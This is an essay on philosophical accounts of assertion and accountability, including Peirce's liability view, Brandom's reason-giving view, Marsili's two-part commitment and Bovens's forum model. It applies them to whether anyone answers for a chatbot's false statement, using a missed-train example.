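# Accountability for AI statements: whether holding a speaker to what they said requires commitments and stakes

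## What it means to hold a speaker to a statement

When one person tells another that something is so, the listener gains the right to ask what the speaker meant, demand reasons, expect a correction if the claim proves false, and think less of the speaker afterwards. Accountability for statements is this relation, in which others may question a speaker, judge the answer and impose consequences. Philosophers have mostly approached it through assertion, the act of stating that something is so, as opposed to guessing, quoting, reciting or pretending. The subject now has practical importance because of chatbots, products that hold conversations using a language model, which is a trained network that produces text. Much of that text has the form of assertion, and people disagree about who is accountable for it. Some say nobody is, while others say that people or companies speak through the system.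 A third group thinks reliable output is enough, and a fourth holds that AI systems themselves partly meet the conditions for accountability.

Suppose a traveller asks a station ticket clerk about trains home, and the clerk says "the last train leaves at 23:40". A second traveller asks the chatbot on the station's website the same question and gets the same sentence. The last train actually leaves at 23:10, and both travellers miss it.

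The traveller who spoke to the clerk can go back to the window and ask what he meant, since "the last train" could be the last one on Saturdays or the last one to another terminus. She can ask how he knew. She can expect him to take the claim back and stop giving other travellers the same time. She can also penalise him for the mistake, by complaining to the station manager or by never trusting him again. The second traveller can type all these demands into the chat window, but whether they make sense there depends on why it makes sense to put them to the clerk.

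### Uttering a sentence and asserting it

The clerk could have said the same words without claiming they were true. If he had said "if the last train leaves at 23:40, you have time for a coffee", he would have left open when the train leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that the German logician Gottlob Frege used conditionals like this to separate a thought from the act of putting it forward as true. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce likewise held that a proposition stays the same whether someone affirms it, denies it, doubts it or asks whether it is true. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, later distinguished saying words with a certain meaning from what a speaker does in saying them, such as asserting, asking or warning.

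Grammar is a poor guide to which of these acts has taken place. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that no conventional sign could mark an utterance as a real assertion, because actors and jokers would use the sign too. Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, adds the case of someone translating another person's false claim. The listener may well believe the claim but has no business rebuking the translator, who never asserted it. Speakers can also convey information without directly asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* gives the example of a hotel concierge who tells arriving guests "we regret that the pool will be closed today". Formally the sentence is about regret and takes the closure for granted, yet the guests learn about the closure just as well as if the concierge had announced it. So a chatbot's output may read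 like a statement of fact, or be worded oddly or indirectly, but neither shows whether anyone has stated it.

### Peirce on liability

In Peirce's account, the clerk adds to the bare words by taking responsibility for them. Peirce illustrates this with a very formal case, the affidavit. A man swears to a statement before a notary or magistrate, and by doing so arranges to suffer bad consequences if it is false. Peirce thought that everyday assertion has the same structure without the written penalties. The speaker still risks a forfeit, one "no smaller for being unnamed", which is usually the loss of other people's esteem.

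*Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* (Boyd, 2016) collects the passages in which Peirce gives his reasons. For Peirce, an assertion is an attempt to get someone to believe something, and the listener has a reason to believe it because the speaker will suffer if it is false. He contrasts this with polite formulas such as "I am perfectly delighted to see you", which nobody takes as evidence of anything, because nobody suffers for saying them falsely. On this view, the traveller has reason to believe the clerk because a clerk who gives out wrong times gets a bad name. A related idea is the assurance theory of testimony, on which a listener may rely on a speaker's word because the speaker vouches for it.

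Shapiro's *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (2020) calls Peirce's view a liability account. On its first formulation, to assert something is to say it in a way that intentionally makes oneself liable to adverse consequences if it turns out not to be so. Few people would risk those consequences for a claim they did not believe, which explains why an assertion normally expresses belief and why it can give a listener grounds to believe the claim. The account also explains what a speaker achieves by retracting, since retraction ends the liability from then on.

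Wagers are a problem for the formulation. Someone who bets ten pounds on 23:40 also loses out if the time is wrong, but a bet is not an assertion. Peirce saw this and distinguished the two by what the speaker wants from the other party. The bettor hopes the other person will take the opposite side, whereas the asserter hopes the other person will come to share responsibility for the same claim.

Shapiro's own objection is more fundamental because it concerns the traveller's question "how did you know?". He imagines a speaker who has done some detective work and declares that he will eat his hat if Smith turns out to be innocent. If someone then produces an apparent proof of Smith's innocence, the speaker has to deal with it to avoid eating his hat. But if someone merely asks why he thinks Smith is guilty, he can reply "just wait and you'll see". It is hard to see what undertaking he has broken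 by saying this, since he promised to eat his hat if he was wrong and is still ready to do so.

Some philosophers think the duty to give reasons follows from liability. Gary Watson holds that asserters commit themselves primarily to a claim's being defensible, and that their responsibility to defend it when challenged derives from that commitment. Shapiro answers that it is unclear why guaranteeing a claim's truth or defensibility would create such a duty. The objection looks right, at least against liability taken by itself. An insurer that pays out for missed connections loses money when trains run late, but it owes nobody an argument that they will run on time. A railway could likewise refund every traveller its chatbot misled without explaining how anyone knew the train times.

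### Brandom on reasons

Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, explains assertion in terms of giving reasons. On his view, someone who asserts a claim licenses others to repeat it and takes on responsibility for justifying it if challenged. If a ticket clerk says that the last train leaves at 23:40, a porter who overhears may repeat this to a passenger. If the passenger doubts it, the porter can reply that the clerk said so, and it is then up to the clerk to justify the claim.

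The clerk can then meet that burden in several ways. He can cite something from which the time follows, such as the printed timetable. He can say that he saw it on the departure board, or defer in turn to the controller who told him. He can also show that the challenger has no good grounds for the doubt. If he can do none of this, he has to take the claim back. For Brandom, only a rival assertion with an equal initial claim to be heard, such as "the board says 23:10", counts as a challenge. Michael Rescorla, who defends a related account, counts any request for justification. This fits the traveller's situation better, since a stranger to the station has no rival time to offer.

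Ball raises two objections. The first is that speakers can run out of reasons. Someone who says there is a goldfinch in the yard can add that she sees it, and if a listener challenges that too, she may have nothing more to offer, yet she still seems within her rights. Ball concludes that knowledge gives a speaker the right to assert something, whether or not she can support it with further assertions. The second objection concerns the license to repeat what someone else has said. If the clerk lies and the porter repeats the lie in good faith, the porter has an excuse. But only someone who has done something wrong needs an excuse, so the lie cannot have given him the right to repeat it. Brandom has a partial reply, since he holds that speakers can pass on the right to make a claim only if they had that right themselves, and Ball accepts that this might help. The first objection is harder to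 answer, because it limits how much a speaker can be required to say in defense of a claim, even though she still has a duty to respond to challenges.

A speaker can also refuse to justify a claim. John MacFarlane describes someone who admits she has no reply to the objections to her claim but says she stands by it anyway. Listeners would still treat her as having asserted something. Shapiro defends Brandom by pointing to what Brandom calls bare assertions, in which a speaker takes on the responsibility to justify and at the same time disowns it. Such cases can be exceptions but not the general rule, because the point of the license is that a listener can fall back on the speaker. If speakers in general refused to justify anything, listeners would have nobody to fall back on. A source that attaches a disclaimer to everything it produces is closer to that general refusal than to MacFarlane's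 single stubborn speaker.

Brandom's account also recovers much of what Peirce wanted. A clerk who cannot answer challenges loses credibility, and people stop relying on his word to support their own claims. Retracting a statement does not fully restore that credibility. If he gives out times carelessly and withdraws each one when questioned, he has met his obligation every time, but travellers will still learn to ask someone else.

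### Commitment in two parts

In *The definition of assertion* (2024), Marsili defines committing to a claim as becoming responsible for it in two ways. The first is liability, which means that others may criticise the speaker if the claim is false. Marsili calls this "accountability", which is easily confused with the wider relation of holding a speaker to a statement. The second is discursive responsibility, the duty to answer fair challenges by defending the claim or taking it back.

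Marsili argues that a speaker can be open to blame for a claim without having to defend it, and can have to defend a claim without being open to blame for it. At a dinner for co-workers, a man says he bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together. He knows that he never invited one of them and that he begged the other to stay behind in the office. Because he presented the claim as a guess, he can brush off the question of how he knows, but he has still misled his colleagues, and they may hold it against him. The reverse happens in competitive debating, where a speaker defends a thesis that everyone present knows to be false. Opponents may demand arguments from her, but it would be silly to blame her for the falsehood. Marsili also agrees with Shapiro that Peirce's account has a gap, because a reputation at risk gives a speaker an incentive to answer challenges but not a duty to do so.

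A guess and an assertion are open to different challenges. "What makes you think that?" challenges the speaker's grounds, "Is that true?" challenges the claim itself, and "Do you really know that?" challenges both. Suppose the clerk had said "I guess the last train leaves at 23:40". The traveller could fairly ask what made him think so. If she asked whether it was true, he could reply that he was only guessing, and she would have no complaint. But he said flatly that the train leaves at 23:40, so he cannot avoid the question so easily. One can therefore test whether a sentence carries discursive responsibility by asking whether its producer has to answer "Is that true?", and this test is more discriminating than grammar.

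A challenge can be out of place because it is redundant or because it is illegitimate, and the test has to distinguish the two. If the clerk and the traveller are both looking at a working departure board that shows 23:40, asking "is that true?" is redundant, because the board is already justification enough for what the clerk said. If the clerk shouts "stand back from the edge!", the same question is illegitimate, because he has made no claim that could be true or false. Only an illegitimate challenge shows that the speaker had no discursive responsibility.

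Marsili thinks that asserting a claim takes more than committing oneself to it. Peter Pagin had objected that a person could announce "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed" and thereby accept all the responsibilities without saying that Socrates never existed. Marsili largely accepts the point and also requires the speaker to express the claim and present it as true. Not everyone thinks Pagin's case succeeds, but the distinction between accepting responsibility for a claim and making it is useful outside philosophy. For example, a railway that prints "we accept responsibility for the times our staff give" takes on liability for those times without telling anyone what they are.

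A speaker who has a good excuse for a false statement is still answerable for it. If the clerk read 23:40 from a timetable that head office had failed to update, it would be harsh to blame him. Marsili gives the similar case of a medieval scholar who says that the Sun goes round the Earth, relying on the best science of the day. Excusing such a speaker presupposes that he was answerable for the claim, since otherwise there would be nothing to excuse. Similarly, others may have a right to blame an anonymous speaker who escapes every actual penalty because nobody can trace them.

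### Attributing a mistake and holding someone to account for it

Excuses differ from exemptions, which apply when it makes no sense to expect better of someone at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces this distinction to P. F. Strawson and its usual vocabulary to Watson. Others may still demand proper care from a person with an excuse, like the clerk with the outdated timetable, but they cannot reasonably make the full demand of a small child, who is exempt. Strawson wrote that people take an objective attitude towards those who are exempt and regard them as something to manage, cure or train. Most people would take this attitude to a faulty ticket machine, but it is less obvious what attitude they ought to take to a chatbot that apologises when someone corrects it.

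Watson drew a further distinction in 1996, in reply to the philosopher Susan Wolf. Wolf had complained that responsibility is shallow in theories that hold a person responsible for whatever flows from his own values, even if a traumatic childhood gave him those values and left him unable to see what is wrong with them. Watson answered by separating attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it comes from that person's own values and shows what they are, so if the clerk gave a wrong time because he could not be bothered to look it up, the mistake is attributable to him. Accountability involves other people, who demand certain conduct of him and respond adversely when he falls short, and their response has to be fair. Watson allowed that a man from squalid circumstances might act in ways that are truly his own, yet it could be questionable to blame him by standards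 he had hardly any chance to learn. Levy writes in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that someone is accountable for an act, in Watson's sense, if others may fairly apply sanctions to them because of it.

The distinction matters for chatbots because attribution in a loose sense is often easy. Server records can show which system produced the sentence about 23:40, and testers can find out whether that system regularly invents departure times. This still falls short of attributability in Watson's sense, which requires the system to have values that the act expresses. It also leaves open whether anyone could fairly demand better of the system. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that a person is always responsible "to others for something". The records can show what the system would be responsible for, but not to whom, or why it would owe them anything.

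In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the usage Bovens found in the institutions of the European Union, where people applied the word to almost anything good. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist, and the actor can be a person or an organisation. In the case of the wrong train time, the traveller is a forum with little power, and the station manager who receives her complaint is a forum with more.

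Scholars of government had disagreed over whether the definition of accountability should include possible sanctions. Some thought reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens sided with those who include sanctions, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Nobody has to impose one. He preferred the word "consequences", partly because a forum may also reward an actor and partly because ombudsmen in many countries get results even though they cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman exposes the failing, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency, so the consequences can come from somewhere other than the forum that asked the questions.

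Publishing information does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine what an organisation publishes. A railway that posted every chatbot conversation online would be transparent, but a traveller with a complaint might still find that nobody had a duty to reply. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A scrupulous clerk has the virtue even if the station has no complaints procedure. Praising a chatbot as careful or honest likewise attributes something like the virtue to it, but does not show that a mechanism exists.

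Bovens designed his definition for officials and agencies. He does not extend it to single statements himself, but it fits them quite closely. Marsili's discursive responsibility corresponds to the obligation to explain and justify, and his liability corresponds to the consequences. Bovens adds the requirement that someone be in a position to ask for an explanation.

### Four conditions

On these accounts, the traveller's demands all make sense only if the speaker meets four conditions.

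To be held to a statement, a speaker must be able to say what they meant, because most sentences leave something open. "The last train" does not specify a destination or a day of the week, and until someone settles those points there is no definite claim to judge true or false, or to challenge. Philosophers disagree about how far a speaker answers for what a sentence conveys beyond its explicit wording, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Emma Borg holds that the degree of responsibility varies with how explicitly the speaker put the point. On any of these views, the clerk is specially placed to clarify the statement because he can say which train he had in mind. If he had none in mind and makes up an interpretation on the spot, he is making a new claim rather than reporting what he meant.

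The speaker must be able to defend or revise the claim based on evidence, a condition drawn from Brandom and the discursive half of Marsili's definition. Ball's goldfinch example shows that the speaker does not need an endless supply of reasons, and "I saw it on the board" will often do. But the response must depend on how good the challenge is. A clerk who switched to 23:10 because the traveller raised her voice would give the right time but fail this condition. A clerk who defended 23:40 with a fluent account of a timetable he had never read would also fail it.

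The speaker must last long enough for others to hold it to the claim. Ball argues for this from how retraction works. Retracting a statement ends the commitment that began when the speaker made it, although the speaker still said it. A commitment therefore needs someone who remains committed from the moment of speaking until the retraction. In the case of the last train, that may be only a night. When the traveller comes back in the morning, she may find a different clerk, who can give her the right time and apologise on behalf of the railway, but it is doubtful whether he can take back what his colleague said.

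The speaker must have something to lose. Peirce treats this as central to assertion, and Bovens makes it part of accountability by including the consequences an actor may face. Criticism only works as a sanction if it is bad for the speaker, so a right to criticise is not enough. This condition is more open to doubt than the others. A clerk who always explained himself and corrected his errors would give travellers most of what they want, even if he didn't care about his job or reputation. Peirce would reply that travellers first want a reason to believe the clerk before they have checked what he says, and that the risk he runs gives them one.

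A human clerk normally meets all four conditions, so it is easy to overlook that they are separate and that different parties can meet them. An actor in Bovens's sense can be an organisation, so a railway could leave the explaining to its staff and pay compensation from its own funds. Much of the disagreement about chatbots is about whether such an arrangement is good enough, or whether the party that produces the statement has to meet the conditions itself.

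### How a chatbot is made and run

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next small piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and a program adjusts the weights after its errors until it can continue almost any kind of text. Fine-tuning then trains the network to answer questions. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, have people rate or compare its replies, and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Many also use ratings from other models, and tasks whose answers a program can check. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer issues a new version. The deployer is the organisation that offers the chatbot to others, in this case the railway. It usually adds written instructions and may connect the model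 to a live timetable. For each reply, the software feeds the model those instructions and the conversation so far. The model generates its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so it can answer the same question with 23:40 for one traveller and 23:10 for the next. Copies of the same weights serve a great many conversations at once, and nothing passes between conversations unless the surrounding software saves it and feeds it back in. If the railway's software saves nothing, the traveller who opens a new chat in the morning to complain will probably reach the same weights, with no trace in them of what the chatbot told her the night before.

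## The view that no one stands behind an AI statement

If the neural network that receives the traveller's complaint in the morning has no trace of the night before, one natural conclusion is that nobody told her anything. On this view, the words "the last train leaves at 23:40" appeared on her screen, and perhaps the railway owes her a taxi fare, but there is no speaker to question and no one who could take the claim back. An essayist and three academic philosophers have recently defended views of this kind. They argue that present AI systems lack something human speakers have, and that without it a sentence on a screen is not a real assertion. Their arguments differ over what is missing, and so over what sort of AI system would overturn them.

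### What lies behind the words

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that people who read or listen to others care mainly about the thinking that produced the words. He writes that a sentence from a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". He concludes that it cannot be testimony, which is a statement that others may believe on the speaker's word, and that nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

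Benson-Tilsen argues that the thinking behind a text affects both how a reader should interpret it and how she should deal with whoever published it. He raises an objection himself: if two people think quite differently but publish exactly the same text, the difference seems not to matter to a reader who has only the text to go on. But suppose a clerk gives a traveller a departure time of 23:40. If he read it off the departure board, she can infer that he looked at the board and could probably tell her the platform as well. If he made it up to get rid of her, she can infer neither, although he used the same words.

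Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's more modest reason for caring who wrote a text. He argues that a text written by an expert gives better evidence that its view is worth thinking about than one generated by a language model. He therefore does not want AI-written emails about philosophy, and he thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. His argument would weaken if models came to produce philosophy worth reading as often as experts do. Even then, a good track record would not supply what Benson-Tilsen wants from a speaker.

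Benson-Tilsen thinks an assertion commits the speaker to several things. The speaker implies that the words mean roughly what the listener takes them to mean, that follow-up questions would clear up any doubt, and that the claim is relevant and represents the speaker's real view. The speaker also implies that the belief came from a process that generally leads to true beliefs, and that this process will continue if the listener wants to pursue the matter. A clerk who has said 23:40 may notice at 22:50 that the board has changed and run after the traveller to tell her. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is no mind behind a model's text that mulls over its contradictions, runs experiments or comes back later with a correction.

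The speaker also stakes some reputation. Listeners keep a record of who has been right, often a separate one for each subject, and they make allowances for guesses and jokes. A speaker who turns out to be wrong can admit the mistake, but he cannot fairly claim afterwards that he was only posting AI output for fun and that nobody should have taken it seriously. This is close to Peirce's idea of a forfeit, but here the record also helps everyone else decide whom to trust on which subjects.

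Listeners may also want to cross-examine a speaker and trace a claim to its origin. Benson-Tilsen imagines that David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on what Eve told them, David has one witness, not two, and he needs to know it. Similarly, two strangers on the station platform could tell the traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40, and she could take this as confirmation when both of them got it from the chatbot. Benson-Tilsen worries that such claims look like a consensus when nobody has said "I have seen this and I am telling you so".

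### How much depends on the models of 2025

Benson-Tilsen's main premise is that "as of 2025" the text of language models does not have the right mental elements behind it, which leaves open that the text of later systems might. Several readers thought the premise was already false.

One commenter said that a model of the time, given a hard scientific task, would write code, correct its own mistakes and look up obscure topics. The commenter said it did everything except learn from the exchange, because nobody updated its weights afterwards. Benson-Tilsen replied that he meant investigation that leads to new and interesting concepts. He accepted that models may well have whatever mental states one needs for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. He thought they lacked the "distal" states, meaning the deeper processes that generate concepts. Another commenter complained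 that nobody else uses "investigating" in this sense. This commenter agreed that models were not driven to look for new concepts, but said they did find some in brief flashes when someone pushed them hard.

The commenters have the stronger argument. A clerk who walks over to the board and checks it has investigated in every sense that matters to the traveller, without inventing a concept. The claim about new concepts is also a claim about ability, and models have become far better at sustained research since the essay appeared. Some of the essay's other complaints are outdated for the same reason, such as the complaint that models give vague or false summaries where a person would say "I don't know".

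Another reader observed that the essay's charges apply equally to anonymous human writing, since readers know nothing about the author and cannot question them. Benson-Tilsen disagreed, replying that readers can question an anonymous author, who may answer, and that the author's life experience still shows in the text. But a chatbot also answers questions, usually faster than an anonymous author does. His distinction therefore holds only if the human's answers draw on the same thinking that produced the original claim and the chatbot's do not. Whether a chatbot's answers do is a question for experiment.

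Others replied that a model cannot write without constructing a simulated author, so somebody always writes the text, even if only a character. That may describe how the text is produced, but it gives the traveller little basis for holding anyone accountable. Another commenter, otherwise sympathetic to AI systems, noted in passing that characters in a book have no reputation. For example, a station clerk in a novel can be helpful and consistent throughout the book and still have no reputation to lose when a reader misses a train.

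Perhaps the most useful comment compares two imaginary posts. One is a two-thousand-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Anybody with a computer can check the number, so it keeps its value even if a model produced it. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, from interviews with Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model made those up, they are worth nothing, even if nobody can tell. The more readers have to take on trust, then, the more they need somebody to stand behind the words. This narrows Benson-Tilsen's claim without refuting it, because his own examples are mostly hard for listeners to verify, such as expert opinion and personal stories. A train time lies somewhere between the two posts, because the traveller could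 check the board but asks a clerk to avoid having to.

Readers also questioned the case of the identical texts, arguing that two long texts do not come out the same by chance. If a person carefully checks a model's draft and leaves it alone because it is right, the checking is part of what produced it. Benson-Tilsen largely accepted this, saying that his objection shrinks to the extent that the person would have changed the text wherever it was wrong. He had already written in the essay that the more someone rewrites a model's text, the less he objects to it. A person can then vouch for the text, and the dispute is more about people who publish AI text as their own than about the model. One commenter wrote that even if language models have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who posts it.

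The essay's points about traceable claims and reputation do not depend on its judgements about what models could do in 2025. Traceability is partly a matter of product design, since a railway can have its chatbot show the timetable entry it used. Travellers can keep a record of a chatbot's mistakes just as they can of a clerk's, but it is harder to say why that record should matter to the chatbot.

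### Sanctions and the self-correcting thermometer

That difficulty is central to Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument in *AI assertion* (2025). They hold that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

Butlin and Viebahn conclude that purely pretrained models fail the first requirement and that some fine-tuned models may meet it. A purely pretrained model that completes "the last train leaves at" with 23:40 has performed its function if that is a plausible continuation, even if the time is wrong. Fine-tuning for correct answers, or for answers that stick to a supplied document, may give a model's outputs the function of being true or informative. Any chatbot that a railway would offer its customers is fine-tuned.

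The second requirement comes from thinking of assertion as a social practice with norms, such as a norm against saying what is false. The philosopher Peter Pagin compares assertion with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. Some say the norms of assertion are in force for a speaker only if the speaker understands them, and others say the speaker has to commit to them intentionally. Either answer raises the long-disputed question of whether language models understand or intend anything. Butlin and Viebahn avoid that question by looking at what other people can do to a speaker who breaks the norms.

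Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanctions. Other people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots easily meet the first condition, because users and testers can record how often a system is right and how consistent it is. Some may meet the second, since the human ratings used in fine-tuning partly concern credibility. Butlin and Viebahn think that even advanced chatbots fail the third, because losing credibility is not against their interests.

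Butlin and Viebahn argue that responding to criticism is not enough, using the example of a thermometer with a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. They say it meets the first two conditions, yet it would be implausible to hold that it makes assertions or that the button punishes it. The chatbot on the station's website doesn't adjust even this much, because its weights stay fixed however many travellers complain. The people who rated the model in training were not the travellers who rely on it, so even the second condition holds only loosely.

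The example explains well why correction differs from sanction. Pressing the button is maintenance, and people take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards the thermometer. The example is less convincing as proof that a speaker needs interests, because the thermometer lacks so much else. Nobody can ask it how it arrived at 19 degrees or whether it meant the air or the wall. If an engineer somehow made the button painful, the thermometer would have an interest in accuracy, but it would still be odd to say that it had asserted anything. Showing that interests are necessary would require a speaker who lacks only interests, such as a clerk who explains himself and corrects his errors but cannot be worse off for any of them, and intuitions about that clerk are much less firm than those about a thermometer.

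The third condition, that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker, also raises a question about small children. Williams and Bayne remark that losing credibility is not bad for a toddler in any robust sense, although toddlers do learn from being told that an animal is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. They take chatbots' mixed results on the three conditions as a sign of something short of full assertion, whereas Butlin and Viebahn see a plain failure. Indifferent adults are less of a problem for the condition, because losing credibility can be bad for speakers who do not care about it, such as a clerk who shrugs off every complaint and eventually loses his job.

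Butlin and Viebahn give no theory of what it takes to have interests, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something, either in itself or in its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. Because their verdict depends on this judgement about the nature of current systems, a chatbot that never gave a wrong train time would still fail their test.

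### Respect between conversational partners

The third argument starts from an example similar to the station. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller had asked why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. The message has the same function either way, and passengers learn about the gate change from it. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) thinks it is too easy to answer that computers have no beliefs or intentions. A defender of AI assertion could grant this, call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion", and add that it passes on knowledge just as a human announcement does. Almotahari therefore looks for a difference in how the two announcements pass on knowledge.

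His first premise is that a cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", which means giving proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation. The idea of cooperation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation generally try to contribute what its accepted purpose requires, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The idea of respect comes from Stephen Darwall, for whom respecting something means being disposed to give it proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. Such respect need not be moral or warm, as when a boxer respects an opponent's left hook.

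Almotahari gives an example of how such respect binds people. A stranger looks lost at a train station, and a passer-by may have only a weak duty to help her. But if he asks whether she needs help finding something, then cuts off her answer to say he was just curious and wishes her luck, he has wronged her and shown that he does not know how to hold a conversation. By asking, he began something they were to do together.

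The second premise is that present language models cannot have discursive respect. Almotahari presents it as his version of the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who benefits from a partner's respect and gives none back is a free rider. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing, whereas someone who walks off while another person is in the middle of a sentence owes an explanation or an apology. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no respect for the user. People have told him that they feel they ought to be polite to chatbots, and he compares them to players who dislike video games that reward cruelty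 to virtual animals. The players know that the animals are not real, but the make-believe still affects their feelings.

These premises imply that present models cannot be cooperative speakers. The argument then adds that making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do. This in turn requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker, because in the successful cases the listener gains knowledge through a joint effort. If the traveller discovered that the clerk had not cared at all what she wanted to know, she would lose the justification his word had given her, although she might have other evidence that he was usually right. Almotahari concludes that present language models cannot make assertions. He allows that people may still learn from them, perhaps as they learn from a reliable clock, or as macaques learn from one another's calls.

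The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a chatbot lacks discursive respect because users owe it nothing. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to give the other person's goal its proper weight, and this definition does not mention vulnerability. Yet he appeals to vulnerability to explain why nobody owes a chatbot anything, saying that disrespect can make a person feel small and that present models cannot be harmed in that way. If a chatbot had the disposition but could not be hurt, closing the tab would still wrong nobody, so the lack of an obligation would not show that the disposition was missing. Almotahari can reply that he is asking whether a model has any state with the same significance as respect, and that giving rise to obligations is part of that significance. But the traveller relies on the clerk's respect because it ties his answer to what she needs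 to know, and it is hard to see why that would require a speaker who can be hurt.

Almotahari also supports the second premise more directly. Language models learn to produce plausible continuations without regard to their truth, which some people in the technology industry have compared with bullshitting, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking without caring whether what one says is true. This describes pretraining, but it does not obviously describe models that developers have further trained to give correct answers. Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between these two kinds of model counts against his argument here.

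### Indifferent people

Almotahari's argument does not rule out human speakers who don't care about the person in front of them, because speakers need only be able to take a listener's needs seriously, even if they don't always do so. A bored clerk could have taken a traveller's needs seriously, which is why she can resent it when he does not. Liars have this ability too. They deceive people by pretending to do their part in a cooperative exchange, and the pretence works only because exchanges are normally honest. A clerk who gets the times right purely to keep his job probably counts as respectful in the relevant sense, just as the boxer does.

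Almotahari accepts that some very young children and some people with severe mental illness cannot speak cooperatively, and he says that they make assertions only in a loose, everyday sense. People manage them rather than blame them for being uncooperative, much as Strawson said of those exempt from blame. Almotahari reserves the strict sense of "assertion" for speech whose function is to pass on knowledge directly in a shared inquiry, and he studies it through its best examples, as a chemist studies gold from pure samples. His conclusion about language models concerns assertion in this strict sense. He also sets aside human announcers who perform a mindless task robotically, an exception that may cover a fair number of station announcements.

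This limits what the argument can establish about accountability. People usually call a speaker to account when something has gone wrong, and explaining the cases where everything goes well may not settle who has to answer in the others. The announcer who drones through platform numbers may not pass on knowledge in Almotahari's favoured way even when he is right. When he gets a number wrong, his passengers can still complain about him, and he has to answer them.

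Almotahari thinks his argument also bears on whether a chatbot can say what it meant. He borrows from Michael Dummett the idea that someone who can only sort final chess positions into wins and losses does not understand winning, because they must also know that players aim to win. In the same way, understanding what it is for an English sentence to be true includes knowing how to let truth govern what one tells people. Almotahari thinks that a speaker incapable of discursive respect lacks this knowledge, and he asks how such a speaker could know what its sentences mean. He offers this as a challenge, not a proof, and the doubts about his second premise apply to it too.

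### Three requirements that can come apart

Benson-Tilsen requires a mind that continues to inquire, Butlin and Viebahn require interests that a loss of credibility can damage, and Almotahari requires the moral standing that obliges others to show respect in return. An AI system could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. Suppose the railway ran a system that monitored the timetable all night, recorded what it had told each traveller and where the information came from, and sent corrections when a train changed. The system would have much of what Benson-Tilsen requires, but not a reputation that matters to it. If nothing could be good or bad for the system, it would also fail to meet the other two requirements.

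A different system might be conscious and suffer whenever its credibility fell, but forget every conversation as soon as it ended. It could pass Butlin and Viebahn's test yet have no continuing inquiry for Benson-Tilsen to question. Butlin and Viebahn's test is closer to Almotahari's, since both require that things can go badly for the speaker, though the two differ. A system might care a lot about keeping its place on the railway's website, and so have something to lose from a bad record, but not mind at all when users cut it off mid-sentence. On Almotahari's account, users would owe that system no discursive respect.

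Anyone who says that no one stands behind an AI statement should therefore say which of these things is missing, because different evidence would count against the claim in each case. Marsili makes a broader version of this point in his talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*. He argues that AI utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people feel both that language models can assert things and that they cannot.

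In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a contribution to a volume on communicating with AI, Guido Löhr points out that an assertion creates obligations towards particular people. Someone who says that the bank opens on Sundays is responsible to the person he told, not to everyone, for the claim being true and for having good reason to make it. This raises a more practical problem when a chatbot gives a user the wrong time for a film and she looks for whoever owed her the truth. The chatbot seems to be the right target but does not seem capable of bearing the responsibility, and nobody else appears to have taken it on. Löhr sees two ways out. Either chatbots do not really speak, in which case people have no words for what chatbots do or for how to deal with them, or people must broaden their notion of responsibility. He prefers the second.

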